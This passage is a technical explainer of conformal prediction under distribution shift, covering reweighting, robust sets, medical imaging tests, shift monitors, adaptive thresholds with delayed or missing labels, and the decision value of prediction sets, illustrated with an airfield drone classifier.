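If the designer knows how the inputs have changed, a different kind of weighting can restore the full guarantee. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, weight each calibration case by a likelihood ratio:

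w(x) = how common input x is in the new data / how common it is in the calibration data

Weighted conformal prediction counts calibration case i in proportion to w(xᵢ) when setting the threshold, whereas ordinary conformal prediction counts every case equally. The new object is included with weight w(x) and treated as if it had an infinitely high score, which is the weighted version of using n + 1 instead of n. The threshold is the lowest score at which the cases at or below it make up at least 90% of the total weight.

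Night-time objects now make up 80% of objects at the airfield instead of 20%, so each night-time calibration case gets a weight of 4 (80/20) and each daytime case a weight of 0.25 (20/80). With 1,000 calibration cases, the 800 daytime cases then have a total weight of 200 and the 200 night-time cases a total weight of 800, which matches the new mix. As Angelopoulos and Bates explain, the threshold rises when hard cases become more common, so the sets get longer and average coverage returns to 90%. Night coverage can still be lower than day coverage.

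The weighting makes the calibration set less informative. Tibshirani and colleagues estimate the effective sample size with a common rule of thumb, the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. For the airfield this is 1,000²/3,250, or about 308 cases. Coverage would vary between calibration sets with a standard deviation of about 1.7 percentage points, compared with about 1 point for 1,000 equally weighted cases.

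An unusual input can also make the prediction set include every label. If the calibration weights add up to 1,000, an object with a weight of 112 has just over 10% of the combined weight. No finite score threshold can then reach 90% coverage, so the operator sees all four labels. This is a useful warning that the calibration data provide little information about such an object.

Usually the designer must estimate the ratio. Tibshirani and colleagues estimate it by training a second classifier to tell new inputs from calibration inputs. If the classifier gives an input a probability p of being new, the weight is p/(1 − p), up to a constant that cancels out. This requires a sample of new inputs but not their labels. In their test on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections, ordinary intervals with a 90% target covered 82.2% of the shifted cases. Coverage was 90.8% with the true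 weights and 91.0% with estimated ones.

That data set had only five input variables, and the researchers had created the shift with a simple formula. Estimating a likelihood ratio for images is much harder. Weighting also requires that every kind of input in the new data occur in the calibration data, a usual condition stated in *KMM-CP* (2026). If the calibration set has no night images, weighting cannot make up for their absence.

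The guarantee also assumes that the relationship between inputs and labels has not changed. *Conformal Prediction Under Generalized Covariate Shift with Posterior Drift* (2025) tested several methods when this relationship did change. As the shift grew, likelihood-ratio weighting failed to reach the target coverage. Calibrating only on new labelled data, with 100 cases per class, also tended to fall short and gave the largest sets. A method that combined the old and new labelled data maintained its coverage.

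### Correcting for changed label frequencies

Under label shift, the weight depends on the label instead of the input. If birds made up 20% of the calibration cases and now make up 60% of objects, each calibration bird gets a weight of 3. Because the new object's label is unknown, Podkopaev and Ramdas test each candidate label with its own weight, which gives each label a slightly different threshold. The guarantee is exact if the designer knows the new label frequencies.

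The designer can estimate these frequencies from unlabelled data and the model's known error rates. Suppose all objects are drones or birds, and on old labelled data the model classified 90% of the drones and 20% of the birds as drones. If it now classifies 34% of all objects as drones, the share of drones d must satisfy 0.9d + 0.2(1 − d) = 0.34, so d is 20%. With estimated frequencies, the coverage guarantee holds only in the limit of large samples. Estimating the frequencies is still probably easier than estimating a covariate shift, because the designer needs one number per label instead of a ratio for every possible image.

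These estimates are unnecessary if each label has its own threshold, as in the earlier helicopter example. If coverage is at least 90% for each kind of object, average coverage is also at least 90%, however common each kind becomes. Podkopaev and Ramdas point out that prediction sets made this way tend to be longer when the classes overlap.

A shift in class frequencies that spoils the coverage of prediction sets would also mislead an operator who relied on confidence scores. In one example from Podkopaev and Ramdas, two classes are equally common at first and the scores are perfectly calibrated. Then one class rises to 80% of cases. By Bayes' rule, an object with a score of 0.5 for that class now belongs to it 80% of the time. The designer would need the same estimate of the new frequencies to correct either the scores or the prediction sets.

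The designer may not know which kind of shift has occurred. *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025) offers coverage for a family of shifts, including joint changes in inputs and labels, but the designer must specify the family in advance. Another approach labels the new data with the model's own guesses. Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026), in *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, found that this reduced the loss of coverage on three standard image collections but made the sets larger. Their theory assumes a limit on how much the appearance of each class can change. If inputs and labels can change in any way, the designer needs some labelled cases from the new setting, and *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) derives a lower bound on how many.

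### Sets that withstand altered inputs

Reweighting does not help against an adversary, who can change tactics after every correction. *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (2025) shows that image changes too small for a person to notice can cut coverage drastically. Robust conformal methods assume a limit on the size of the change and account for the worst case within that limit.

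At the airfield, the threshold was a nonconformity score of 0.85. Suppose the designer can prove that no alteration within the limit changes any score by more than 0.10. A true label that met the threshold on the original image will then score at most 0.95 on the altered one, so keeping every label that scores up to 0.95 preserves the 90% guarantee. The ambiguous object's set now includes the balloon label, which scores 0.95, so the operator sees all four labels. For an easy object with softmax scores of 0.92 for drone and 0.06 for bird, the set grows from {drone} to {drone, bird}. The higher threshold applies to every object, so sets also grow for the great majority that nobody has altered.

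The size of the sets therefore depends on how tight a limit the designer can prove. *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* (2025) begins its brief history of this work with Gendler and co-workers, who in 2022 used randomised smoothing, which averages the score over many noisy copies of an image so that a small alteration can change the average only slightly. In 2024 Yan and co-workers made the resulting sets significantly smaller. Processing many copies takes computing time, which matters when an operator is watching a moving object. *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (2025) presents a method that needs only one copy.

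A designer who cannot accept longer sets can instead keep the ordinary sets and calculate how far their coverage could fall under an attack of any given size. *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* (2025) makes this calculation possible by using networks whose output can change only by a limited amount for a given change in the input. The operator would get short sets with a lower stated coverage that accounts for the attack.

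None of these guarantees covers alterations beyond the assumed limit. They suit slight pixel changes, but a drone built in the shape of a bird changes the image far more. An adversary may also try to enlarge the sets rather than reduce coverage. *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness with Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes attacks that aim to make the sets as large as possible, so that they are useless to the operator. Robust sets do not defend against this, since they are already larger.

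### Tests on tissue slides, skin images and aerial video

Some of the most detailed evidence on real equipment changes comes from pathology. In *Estimating diagnostic uncertainty in artificial intelligence assisted pathology using conformal prediction*, Olsson, Kartasalo and colleagues (2022) built prediction sets for an AI system that labels prostate biopsies as benign or cancer. They trained it on 6,951 biopsies, calibrated it on 837 with a separate threshold for each label, and aimed for an error rate of 0.1%. A biopsy goes to a pathologist if its set contains both labels.

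On 794 new biopsies from the same laboratory and scanners, the sets made one error and flagged 175 biopsies (22%) for review. The AI system without the sets made 14 errors (2%). The system alone had to label every biopsy, while the conformal version could pass the hard ones to a pathologist, so these figures are not directly comparable.

The calibration set was also too small for the stated target. The counting rule from the proof requires at least 999 calibration cases for each label before a 99.9% set can exclude that label, and the researchers had 471 benign biopsies and 366 with cancer. From their description, a label seems to be excluded once it fits worse than every calibration case with that label. For cancer, that supports a guarantee of 366/367, or about 99.7%. The single error is compatible with both 99.7% and 99.9%.

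The coverage guarantee failed when the equipment changed. Olsson and colleagues scanned 449 slides on two different scanners, which isolated the scanner's effect. The error rate stayed within the target when they trained and tested on the same scanner, but exceeded it at every level they examined when they tested on the other. The prediction sets were also invalid on 330 slides from a hospital in Stockholm and 1,220 from one in Stavanger, both of which used a different laboratory and scanner. Those hospitals had different proportions of benign biopsies, but that alone should not reduce coverage when each label has its own threshold, so the slides themselves or the way pathologists graded them must have differed.

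Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025), in *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, tested prediction sets on tumour images from five clinics. They trained and calibrated on three clinics, and the sets reached their target coverage at those clinics but not at the other two. Recalibrating on 1,000 labelled images from the new clinics restored coverage. Coverage also fell short when they kept the original clinics and changed only the proportions of the labels.

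Mehrtens and colleagues' second data set, which covers seven skin conditions, shows why a change in label proportions matters. Overall coverage met the target, but it was higher for common moles and fell short for melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. If such a system moved to a specialist clinic that sees more melanoma, average coverage would fall even if the camera and the diseases stayed the same. Recalibration would restore the average, but it needs new labelled images for each clinic, and they ask whether those images would be better used to improve the classifier.

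Aerial test data are more like what an airfield system would see, but the tests do not always include a shift. In *Aerial Image Classification in Scarce and Unconstrained Environments via Conformal Prediction*, Pourkamali-Anaraki (2025) used the middle frames of five-second drone videos of events such as floods, fires and traffic collisions. He found that conformal sets gave useful estimates of uncertainty even with few labelled images, and that temperature scaling did not consistently make the sets smaller. But the calibration and test images came from one collection, so the results do not show whether coverage would hold with a different drone or in a different season. *Conformal Prediction under Levy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts* (2025) uses a more demanding test, with wildlife photographs from different camera positions and years for calibration and use. An airfield system would need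 that kind of test before anyone relied on its coverage at a second site.

### When sets grow and when they stay small and wrong

Longer sets could warn the operator that conditions have changed, but the threshold is fixed, so sets grow only when more labels reach it. A foggy image might get softmax scores of 0.35, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.15, and with the airfield's threshold of 0.15 the operator would see all four labels. A new drone that looks like a bird might score 0.93 for bird, and the operator would see only {bird}, which is wrong but looks the same as a set for an easy object.

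Olsson and colleagues tested prediction sets on 179 biopsies of rare tissue that the AI system had seldom or never met in training. The share of sets with both labels rose from 22% to 80%, a strong warning, and the sets made only 3 errors, compared with 44 for the system on its own. However, only 36 biopsies received a single label, and 3 of those labels (8%) were wrong, compared with 1 of 619 on ordinary tissue. A pathologist who had learned to trust single labels would have been wrong to do so here. Two of the three errors were on Cowper's glands, which are harmless but can resemble cancer, and the study had only six samples of them.

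Mehrtens and colleagues criticise this use of conformal prediction and cite the prostate study as an example. They argue that single-label sets are often more accurate than others, but only because the model's scores are informative, and that conformal prediction does not control the accuracy of single-label sets. They recommend selective classification, which sets a cut-off on the confidence score so that predictions above it reach a chosen accuracy with high probability. This seems the better tool for a system with two labels, where the only choice is whether to trust the model or call a person. It also needs representative calibration data, so a new scanner could invalidate its guarantee.

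A set depends only on the input and the threshold, so if the mix of inputs stays the same and only their relationship to the labels changes, sets of each size will be as common as before. In the sepsis example, the sets for children would look normal while their coverage fell. If an object is outside the list of labels, no set can contain its true label. A paraglider might produce {bird} or all four labels, depending on what it resembles.

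Confidence scores have the same limits, since they come from the same model output. "Bird, 93%" is as misleading as the prediction set {bird} when the object is a new kind of drone. Someone has to look at many cases together to find out that coverage has fallen.

### Monitors that watch for a shift

Olsson and colleagues estimated that a statistical test would need 49 slides to detect the change in their data from the new scanner, 10 for the Stockholm hospital and 12 for Stavanger. The test had a 5% chance of a false alarm, which suits a single check when a hospital installs the system. If the hospital repeated the test every day, false alarms would accumulate.

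A conformal test martingale avoids this by accumulating evidence in a form that can be checked continuously. Prinster and colleagues explain it as a series of bets against exchangeability. For each new case with a known label, the monitor computes that label's p-value, which is low if the label fits unusually badly. If the data are exchangeable, the p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. A gambler who expects harder cases bets on low p-values, for example by multiplying the stake by 1.5 − p after each case. A p-value of 0.05 raises the stake by 45%, and one of 0.9 cuts it by 40%.

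If the data stay exchangeable, the average multiplier is 1, so the gambler cannot expect to gain. The chance that the stake ever reaches 100 times its starting value is then at most 1%, however long the monitor runs. So if the alarm is set at that level, the monitor has at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm.

How quickly the alarm comes depends on the shift. If every new case had a p-value of 0.1, the stake would pass 100 after 14 cases. The reversed day and night mix is harder to detect because three-quarters of the true labels are still within the threshold. If the p-values are otherwise evenly spread, this betting rule would need roughly 190 labelled cases, and by then the sets would have missed about 48 true labels instead of the 19 expected at 90% coverage. A better betting strategy could detect the shift sooner, but a drop in coverage from 90% to 75% will never be obvious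 from a few cases.

The standard version compares each new case with all earlier ones, including those that arrived after the shift. As *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (2026) explains, the post-shift cases gradually fill the comparison pool and start to look typical, so a shift that the monitor misses early becomes harder to detect. Comparing every case with the original calibration set avoids this, but the p-values then depend on one another and the usual proof of a limit on false alarms no longer applies. *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (2026) restores a proven limit by deriving the exact distribution of each new rank given the earlier ones. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) used a fixed comparison set without such a proof and measured a false-alarm rate of at most 1% on four classifiers.

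An alarm can occur even when coverage has not fallen, because a shift toward easier cases also breaks exchangeability. Prinster and colleagues try to separate harmless shifts from harmful ones with two monitors. The first uses only inputs. When it detects a change, the second, which uses labels, begins to reweight the calibration cases as in weighted conformal prediction. If the weights account for the change, for instance when a hospital starts to see more young adults, no alarm follows. If the second monitor raises an alarm although the inputs look normal, the relationship between inputs and labels has probably changed.

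Detecting that kind of change requires true labels, and an airfield may rarely get them. Many objects will fly away before anyone identifies them, and the ones people identify may be close and easy, which would make coverage look better than it is. If reliable labels arrive quickly, the designer can also use them to adjust the threshold as the system runs.

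## Methods that adjust prediction sets as results come in

If someone soon finds out what each object was, the system can adjust its threshold after every result, making the sets larger after a miss and slightly smaller after a hit. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, proposed a simple rule for this and proved that average coverage approaches the target on any sequence of data. Unlike reweighting, this rule doesn't require the designer to know what kind of shift has occurred.

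### One correction after each result

Adaptive conformal inference replaces the fixed error rate α with a level α(t) that changes from one object to the next:

α(t+1) = α(t) + γ(α − err(t))

Here err(t) is 1 if the set for object t missed the true label and 0 otherwise. The step size γ controls how much α(t) changes after each result. For each object, the system uses α(t) in place of α to find the threshold among the calibration scores, so a lower α(t) gives a higher threshold and larger sets.

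Suppose α = 0.1 and γ = 0.05. Each miss lowers the level by 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045, so one miss takes it from 0.1 to 0.055. Each hit raises it by 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005, so nine hits restore it. The level therefore stays the same on average when the sets miss one object in ten. The table shows how the level changes over three misses in a row, with 999 calibration cases.

| Event | Level α(t) | Threshold |
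|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.100 | 900th smallest score |
| First miss | 0.055 | 945th smallest score |
| Second miss | 0.010 | 990th smallest score |
| Third miss | −0.035 | None, so the set has every label |
| Nine hits | 0.010 | 990th smallest score |

After the third miss, the operator sees all four labels for eight objects before the level is positive again. A full set cannot miss an object that belongs to one of the four classes, so the level cannot fall any further. A level above 1 gives an empty set, which always misses, so the level comes back down. α(t) therefore stays between −γ and 1 + γ.

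### Why average coverage reaches the target

Adding up the updates for T objects cancels all the intermediate levels and leaves only the first and the last:

α(T+1) = α(1) + γ(αT − number of misses)

Dividing by γT and rearranging gives the gap between the actual miss rate and the target:

miss rate − α = (α(1) − α(T+1)) / (γT)

The last level lies between −γ and 1 + γ, so the top of this fraction can be no larger than max(α(1), 1 − α(1)) + γ. That gives the bound of Gibbs and Candès:

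|miss rate − α| ≤ (max(α(1), 1 − α(1)) + γ) / (γT)

With α(1) = 0.1 and γ = 0.05, the numerator is 0.95. The bound is 0.19 after 100 objects and 0.019 after 1,000, so the miss rate over those 1,000 must be between 8.1% and 11.9%.

The same formula gives a tighter limit on excess misses than the bound does. The miss rate can exceed 10% only if the level has fallen, and the level can fall by at most 0.15, from 0.1 to −0.05. The miss rate is therefore at most 13% after 100 objects and 10.3% after 1,000. The bound is looser because it also covers miss rates below 10%, which occur when sets are longer than they need to be.

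The derivation makes no assumption about how the objects are chosen, so it holds even if an adversary picks each one after seeing the current threshold. It does require the set of all four labels to include the true one. If more than one object in ten were a paraglider, which is not one of the labels, the level would keep falling and the operator would almost always see all four labels.

Gibbs and Candès tested the rule on numerical intervals for stock volatility, comparing it with intervals that kept the level at 0.1. They plotted coverage over two-year windows for four stocks, which they had picked out of twelve because the fixed level clearly failed on them. During the 2008 financial crisis, for example, the fixed-level intervals failed to cover the volatility of the mortgage company Fannie Mae. Coverage with the adaptive level stayed near 90% throughout, and varied no more than it would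 if misses were independent and occurred at a rate of 10%. They also tested the rule on county results from the 2020 United States election, arranged by time zone. Coverage with the fixed level dropped sharply at each change of zone, while coverage with the adaptive level again stayed near 90%.

Both tests used γ = 0.005, a tenth of the step in the airfield example. A smaller step keeps the level steadier but makes it adjust more slowly. With this step, the bound takes about ten times as many objects to become as tight as in the airfield example. In a simplified model of a drifting environment, Gibbs and Candès found that the best step is the square root of twice the average change in the ideal level from one case to the next. If the ideal level moves by 0.0002 per object, the best step is 0.02, and if it moves four times as fast, the best step doubles. Nobody knows this rate in advance,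 and most later methods try to avoid guessing it.

### What average coverage leaves out

Bhatnagar, Wang and colleagues (2023) show in *Improved Online Conformal Prediction via Strongly Adaptive Online Learning* that a bound on long-run error cannot be the only test of a method, because a trivial strategy can meet it. Showing every label for nine objects in ten and none for the tenth gives 90% coverage on any data, but an operator would learn nothing from such sets. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes the online guarantee as weaker than the ordinary one because it ensures coverage only on average over the stream.

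A milder form of this problem affects adaptive conformal inference itself. Bastani and co-workers objected that it may reach good coverage just by reacting to its own mistakes, with sets that are too small before a miss and too large after it. Gibbs and Candès accept this as a natural criticism in *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022).

The swings occur even when conditions are stable. Suppose the calibration set is so large that the chance of a miss equals α(t). That chance would then vary around 10% with a standard deviation of nearly 5 percentage points for γ = 0.05 and about 1.5 points for γ = 0.005. Occasionally the swings are extreme. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Online conformal prediction with decaying step sizes*, studied a close relative of the rule that moves the score threshold instead of the level. They proved that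 with a constant step and stable data, the coverage of the current threshold will drop to 0% and rise to 100% infinitely often. Long runs of misses or hits eventually happen by chance, and the rule responds to them as if conditions had changed.

They also showed this on ImageNet photographs in random order, where there was no shift to adapt to. They estimated the coverage of each threshold on 5,000 separate images. With a constant step of 0.05, this coverage kept oscillating, although average coverage over the whole sequence quickly settled at 90%. Over windows of 1,000 images, average coverage even looked steadier with the constant step than with the best fixed threshold, because the constant step followed each run of misses with an oversized set that was certain to be right. An engineer who checked only average coverage would therefore prefer the version that gives the operator worse individual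 sets.

### Running several step sizes at once

To avoid having to choose a single step size, Gibbs and Candès (2022) run eight copies of the adaptive rule in parallel, with steps from 0.001 to 0.128, and use a weighted average of their levels. After each result, the method reduces the weight of copies that did badly. It also divides a small share of the total weight equally among all the copies, so that one with a poor record can recover quickly when conditions change.

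The method judges the copies by their pinball loss, which the trivial strategy cannot keep low. This loss compares each copy's level with the highest level at which the set would still have contained the true label. If the copy's level was lower by d, the set was larger than necessary and the loss is αd. If it was higher by d, the set missed the true label and the loss is (1 − α)d. At α = 0.1, a level that is too high therefore gives nine times the loss of one that is too low by the same amount. On stable data, a constant level of 0.1 has an average loss of 0.045, whereas the trivial strategy, which switches between levels of 0 and 1, has an average loss of 0.09.

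Gibbs and Candès proved that over any stretch of a chosen length, the method's average loss is close to that of the ideal sequence of levels. The gap shrinks for longer stretches and grows with the amount of shift. The exact long-run guarantee no longer holds unless the method reacts less strongly over time, but they found the resulting bias too small to matter in practice.

The newer method was compared in simulations with an earlier one by Zaffran and co-workers, which also combines several step sizes but gives old and recent performance similar weight. When jumps in the data went from small to large, the earlier method was slow to increase its step size. When the jumps became small again, it never reduced the step size, and its coverage errors stayed large. The newer method adjusted its step size in both directions but did slightly worse on stable data, because its step size never reaches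 zero.

Bhatnagar and colleagues wanted a guarantee for stretches of every length at once. Their strongly adaptive method starts a new copy of an adaptive rule with every object. Most copies run only briefly, but a few run much longer, so there is usually one that started soon after the latest change and is unaffected by earlier results. The number of active copies grows only with the logarithm of the number of objects, so the method needs little computation. They proved a near-optimal limit on the extra pinball loss over every stretch, along with approximate long-run coverage. On time series and on images under shift, the method had better coverage within short windows than earlier methods, and smaller sets.

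### Borrowing from control engineering

Thermostats and autopilots often use a PID controller, which responds to the current error (the proportional part), the sum of past errors (integral) and the expected trend (derivative). *Conformal PID Control for Time Series Prediction* (2023) applies the same idea to the score threshold:

new threshold = forecast + η(err(t) − α) + r(sum of past values of err − α)

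The middle term is the proportional part, which raises the threshold after a miss and lowers it after a hit, with step size η. In the simplest version, the forecast is the old threshold. The full version forecasts with a second model that predicts how badly the next true label will fit. If scores rise every evening at the airfield, this model can raise the threshold before dusk, whereas the other methods described here have to miss some objects first.

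The integral part r grows as excess misses accumulate. *Relevance-Aware Thresholding in Online Conformal Prediction for Time Series* (2025) gives the usual choice, a tangent function that becomes infinite once the excess reaches (π/2) × C × t/log t, where the designer chooses C. With C = 0.1, this happens at about 23 excess misses after 1,000 objects, or a miss rate of 12.3%. The set then includes every label until the excess falls. The permitted excess rate shrinks as t grows, so the miss rate cannot stay above the target in the long run, even if the forecasts are poor. According to *Sparse Identification of Nonlinear Dynamics with Conformal Prediction* (2025), the proportional part maintains long-run coverage by itself if the scores are bounded, and the integral part stabilises it.

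This is again a guarantee about the average. A good forecast can make the individual sets better, but the theorem doesn't require one.

### Letting the step shrink

Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates reduce the swings on stable data by shrinking the step over time. In their experiments the step for object t was t to the power −0.6, or about 0.063 at the 100th object and 0.016 at the 1,000th. If the objects are independent draws from one source, the threshold converges to the correct value, and under mild conditions the coverage of each new set converges to 90%. This convergence rules out the trivial strategy on stable data. In their tests on ImageNet and on electricity demand in New South Wales, the threshold and its coverage were much steadier than with a constant step.

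The long-run guarantee for arbitrary data still holds but is weaker. For scores between 0 and 1, the bound after 1,000 objects is 0.126 with the shrinking step and 0.021 with a constant step of 0.05. The system also reacts more slowly as the step shrinks. By the 10,000th object the step is 0.004, so if someone then replaces the camera, it would take about 28 misses in a row to raise the threshold by 0.1. The designer can compensate by increasing the step when a monitor detects a shift. Angelopoulos and colleagues proved that the long-run coverage guarantee still holds with such resets if they are rare enough and the step does not shrink too quickly between them.

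A shrinking step with resets seems the best fit of these methods for an airfield with long quiet periods and occasional abrupt changes. It keeps the sets steady most of the time, but it depends on a monitor to detect the changes.

### When labels arrive late

All of these methods update once it is known whether the prediction set contained the true outcome. Gibbs and Candès left delayed results as an open problem in 2021, and several papers from 2026 address it.

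*Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback* (El Halabi and Brandt, 2026) considers labels that arrive a fixed number of steps late. If the delay is 20 objects, the result for object 1 sets the level for object 21, whose result sets the level for object 41, and so on. The system is equivalent to 20 separate copies of the original rule taking turns, each learning from one object in 20. The bound on long-run error becomes 20 times as large. After 1,000 objects it is 0.38 instead of 0.019, and the miss rate could reach 16% instead of 10.3%.

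In the simulations, coverage fell further after an abrupt change when the delay was longer. Recovery did not always take longer, partly because the simulations used a larger step size for the longest delays. After the largest change in the average, recovery took 131 steps with a delay of 5 and 114 with a delay of 40.

One argument is that a delay in receiving labels matters mainly in relation to how long conditions last. If fog lasts an hour and labels arrive the next day, the system enlarges its prediction sets in clear weather because of the previous day's fog. In simulations where each forecast error resembled the one before it, adaptation helped when the delay was shorter than the time over which errors stayed similar, and stopped helping once it was longer. When the data switched at random between two regimes, the ratio of these two times was a much weaker guide to whether adaptation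 would help.

A designer can also keep a single level and apply each correction when its label arrives. *Online Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Panel Data* (2026) proves that guarantees still hold when labels arrive up to D rounds late, but some of the error terms become D times as large. In practice, the danger is that the level overshoots, because the system issues several predictions before it can observe the effect of a correction (*Online Conformal Prediction Methods for Sequential Loss Minimization*, 2026). Suppose the sets miss ten objects in a row before the first label arrives. With γ = 0.05, the ten corrections lower the level from 0.1 to −0.35, and the operator sees all four possible labels for about the next 70 objects. With ten copies taking turns, each copy would drop only to 0.055.

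*The Price of Hard Coverage Constraints in Online Conformal Prediction* (2026) sets the stricter goal that misses never exceed 10% of the objects so far, at any moment and on any data. It proves that d + 1 controllers taking turns can achieve this when labels arrive up to d rounds late. The drawback for the operator is that each controller has to show every label for its first nine objects, because no misses are allowed among them. With a delay of 20 objects there are 21 controllers, so the first 189 sets would contain every label.

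### When some labels never arrive

When labels arrive only some of the time, the simplest remedy is to make each correction larger. *Mirror Online Conformal Prediction with Intermittent Feedback* (2025) describes a version that divides each correction by the probability of seeing the label. If one object in ten gets a label, each correction is ten times as large, so the average correction per object is the same as with full feedback. This preserves long-run coverage in expectation, but the sets change more abruptly. At γ = 0.05, a single observed miss would lower the level from 0.1 to −0.35.

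The remedy works only if the chance of receiving a label does not depend on whether the prediction set was right. *Online Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Panel Data* updates only when a label arrives, and its coverage guarantee extends to all rounds if labels are missing completely at random. At an airfield, labels probably would not be missing at random. Suppose people identify only the 30% of objects that fly close, and the sets miss 10% of these and 30% of the distant ones. The actual miss rate is 24%, but the rate among identified objects matches the 10% target, so the system leaves the threshold unchanged.

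Systems can also lose labels because of computing limits. *Capacity-Constrained Delayed Feedback for Online Conformal Risk Control* (2026) studies systems that can track only a limited number of predictions while they wait for results. These systems lose the labels of the predictions they don't track, even if those labels later become known.

Sometimes the feedback the system receives depends on the operator's response. The system receives the true label if the operator picks it from the set, but a report of "none of these" shows only that the set missed. *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (Yang, Kim and Park, 2026) covers this case. The original adaptive rule can still run on such reports because it needs only hits and misses, but the methods with several step sizes need the true label to work out whether sets at other levels would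 have contained it.

Yang and colleagues treat the choice of threshold as a bandit problem, in which the system tries different thresholds and favours those that have worked well. They also use the fact that if one set missed the correct label, every shorter set would have missed it too. They proved that the miss rate approaches the target or falls below it, even against an adversary who reacts to earlier sets. Earlier work on this kind of feedback required independent draws from one source. Their method assumes that the operator's reports are correct, so if an operator picks the wrong label from the set, the system records a miss as a hit.

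In the hardest case, nobody checks the sets that the system shows. Skalse, Pona and colleagues (2026), in *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback*, let the system either show a set or request the true label, but never both for the same object. At the airfield, a request could mean asking a second observer to identify the object. Their method makes requests at random, which avoids the bias toward close, easy objects, and uses the answers to estimate how each threshold would have performed.

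For a stream of T objects, the method requests a label with probability 1 divided by the cube root of T. The guarantees below assume that it chooses among 32 thresholds and that the designer sets the target to 90%. The coverage figures count each label request as a miss.

| Objects | Share of labels requested | Guaranteed average coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 5% | 66% |
| 1,000,000 | 1% | 85% |

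This guarantee would be of little use to an airfield with a few thousand objects, though actual coverage in the tests was higher than the guaranteed level. Skalse and colleagues tried the method on a classifier that sorts chatbot requests into 14 safety categories. The classifier was 79% accurate on ordinary requests and 59% accurate on requests that people had reworded to evade it. The method used about 5% of the labels and produced larger sets than adaptive conformal inference, which used all of them, but the researchers found the difference surprisingly small. Their guarantee assumes that the inputs are not affected by the system's choices, so it is weaker in this respect than Yang and colleagues' guarantee.

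Operators may also act on only some cases, such as those whose prediction set contains a single label. *Online selective conformal inference* (2025) shows that sets with the right coverage over all cases can leave out the true label far too often among the selected ones. Updating the threshold only on selected cases brings their miss rate close to the target. This suits an operator who learns the outcome only after acting. However, it leaves coverage unchecked for the other cases, which at the airfield might include a helicopter that the operator ignored.

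### What the operator sees when the threshold moves

With these corrections, an operator would see prediction sets change even when the objects look the same. Suppose the system adjusts the score threshold directly, starting from the airfield's 0.85 with a step of 0.05. Each hit lowers the threshold by 0.005, so three hits bring it to 0.835. Helicopter has a nonconformity score of 0.84 in the ambiguous image, so it drops out and leaves {drone, bird}. If the system then misses an object, the threshold rises to 0.88 and helicopter returns. Three misses in a row from 0.85 would raise the threshold to 0.985, high enough to add a second label even to some easy objects.

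A moving threshold makes the length of a set harder to interpret. A long set means that the object is hard for the model to classify when the threshold is fixed, but it may only mean that the system was recently wrong about something else when the threshold moves. Longer sets are a useful warning if conditions have changed, but a few chance misses also lengthen them. A short set could also give false reassurance, because a long run of easy daytime hits lowers the threshold just before harder objects arrive at dusk.

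The tests described here used recorded or simulated data and measured coverage and set size, so they do not show how people respond to these changes. Operators might stop trusting a list if "helicopter" disappears from it and reappears, or they might not notice. Researchers could show two groups the same objects with the same average coverage, using a fixed threshold for one group and a moving threshold for the other. They could compare how often each group is right and how often it accepts a single label that is wrong.

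A designer who wants to limit changes to the threshold in the meantime could use a small or shrinking step, or update the threshold only when a new operator comes on duty. With the second option, each operator would work with one threshold for the whole shift, but if fog came in halfway through, the threshold would not adjust until the next operator took over.

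## What a prediction set is worth to a decision-maker compared with a probability

Coverage and set size describe a prediction set, but an operator also has to act on it, and some mistakes do more harm than others. Suppose an alert at the airfield triggers radio jamming. Jamming is right for a drone, slightly wasteful for a bird or a balloon, and dangerous for a helicopter. Waiting does harm only if the object is a drone.

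| Action | Drone | Bird | Helicopter | Balloon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 0 | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| Wait | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The ambiguous object has scores of 0.48 for drone, 0.31 for bird, 0.16 for helicopter and 0.05 for balloon. If these scores are the true probabilities, the expected loss is 0.16 × 10 + 0.36 × 1 = 1.96 from alerting and 0.48 × 6 = 2.88 from waiting. The operator should therefore alert, even though the object is slightly more likely to be something other than a drone.

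### Putting a value on a display

Hullman and colleagues use statistical decision theory to compare displays. A decision problem has a list of actions, an unknown state (here the true label) and a loss for each combination of action and state. Before choosing an action, the operator sees a signal, such as a score or a prediction set. The researchers prefer this framework to counting correct decisions because an alert can be the best choice on the evidence and still turn out badly, and because counting gives every mistake the same weight.

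Their benchmark is an ideal decision-maker who knows how often each signal occurs with each label and always takes the action with the lowest average loss. The value of a signal is the loss it saves this person:

value = lowest average loss without the signal − lowest average loss with it

Without a signal, the ideal decision-maker must take the same action every time. Suppose only three kinds of image occur at the airfield, and the model's scores are the true probabilities.

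| Image | Share | Drone | Bird | Helicopter | Balloon | Cost of alerting | Cost of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 50% | 0.92 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.17 | 5.52 |
| Ambiguous | 25% | 0.48 | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0.05 | 1.96 | 2.88 |
| Helicopter-like | 25% | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 4.85 | 1.20 |

With no display, the best policy is to alert every time, which gives a loss of 1.79 per object. Someone who sees all four probabilities alerts for the first two kinds of image and waits for the third, which reduces the loss to 0.88. The probabilities are therefore worth 0.91 per object.

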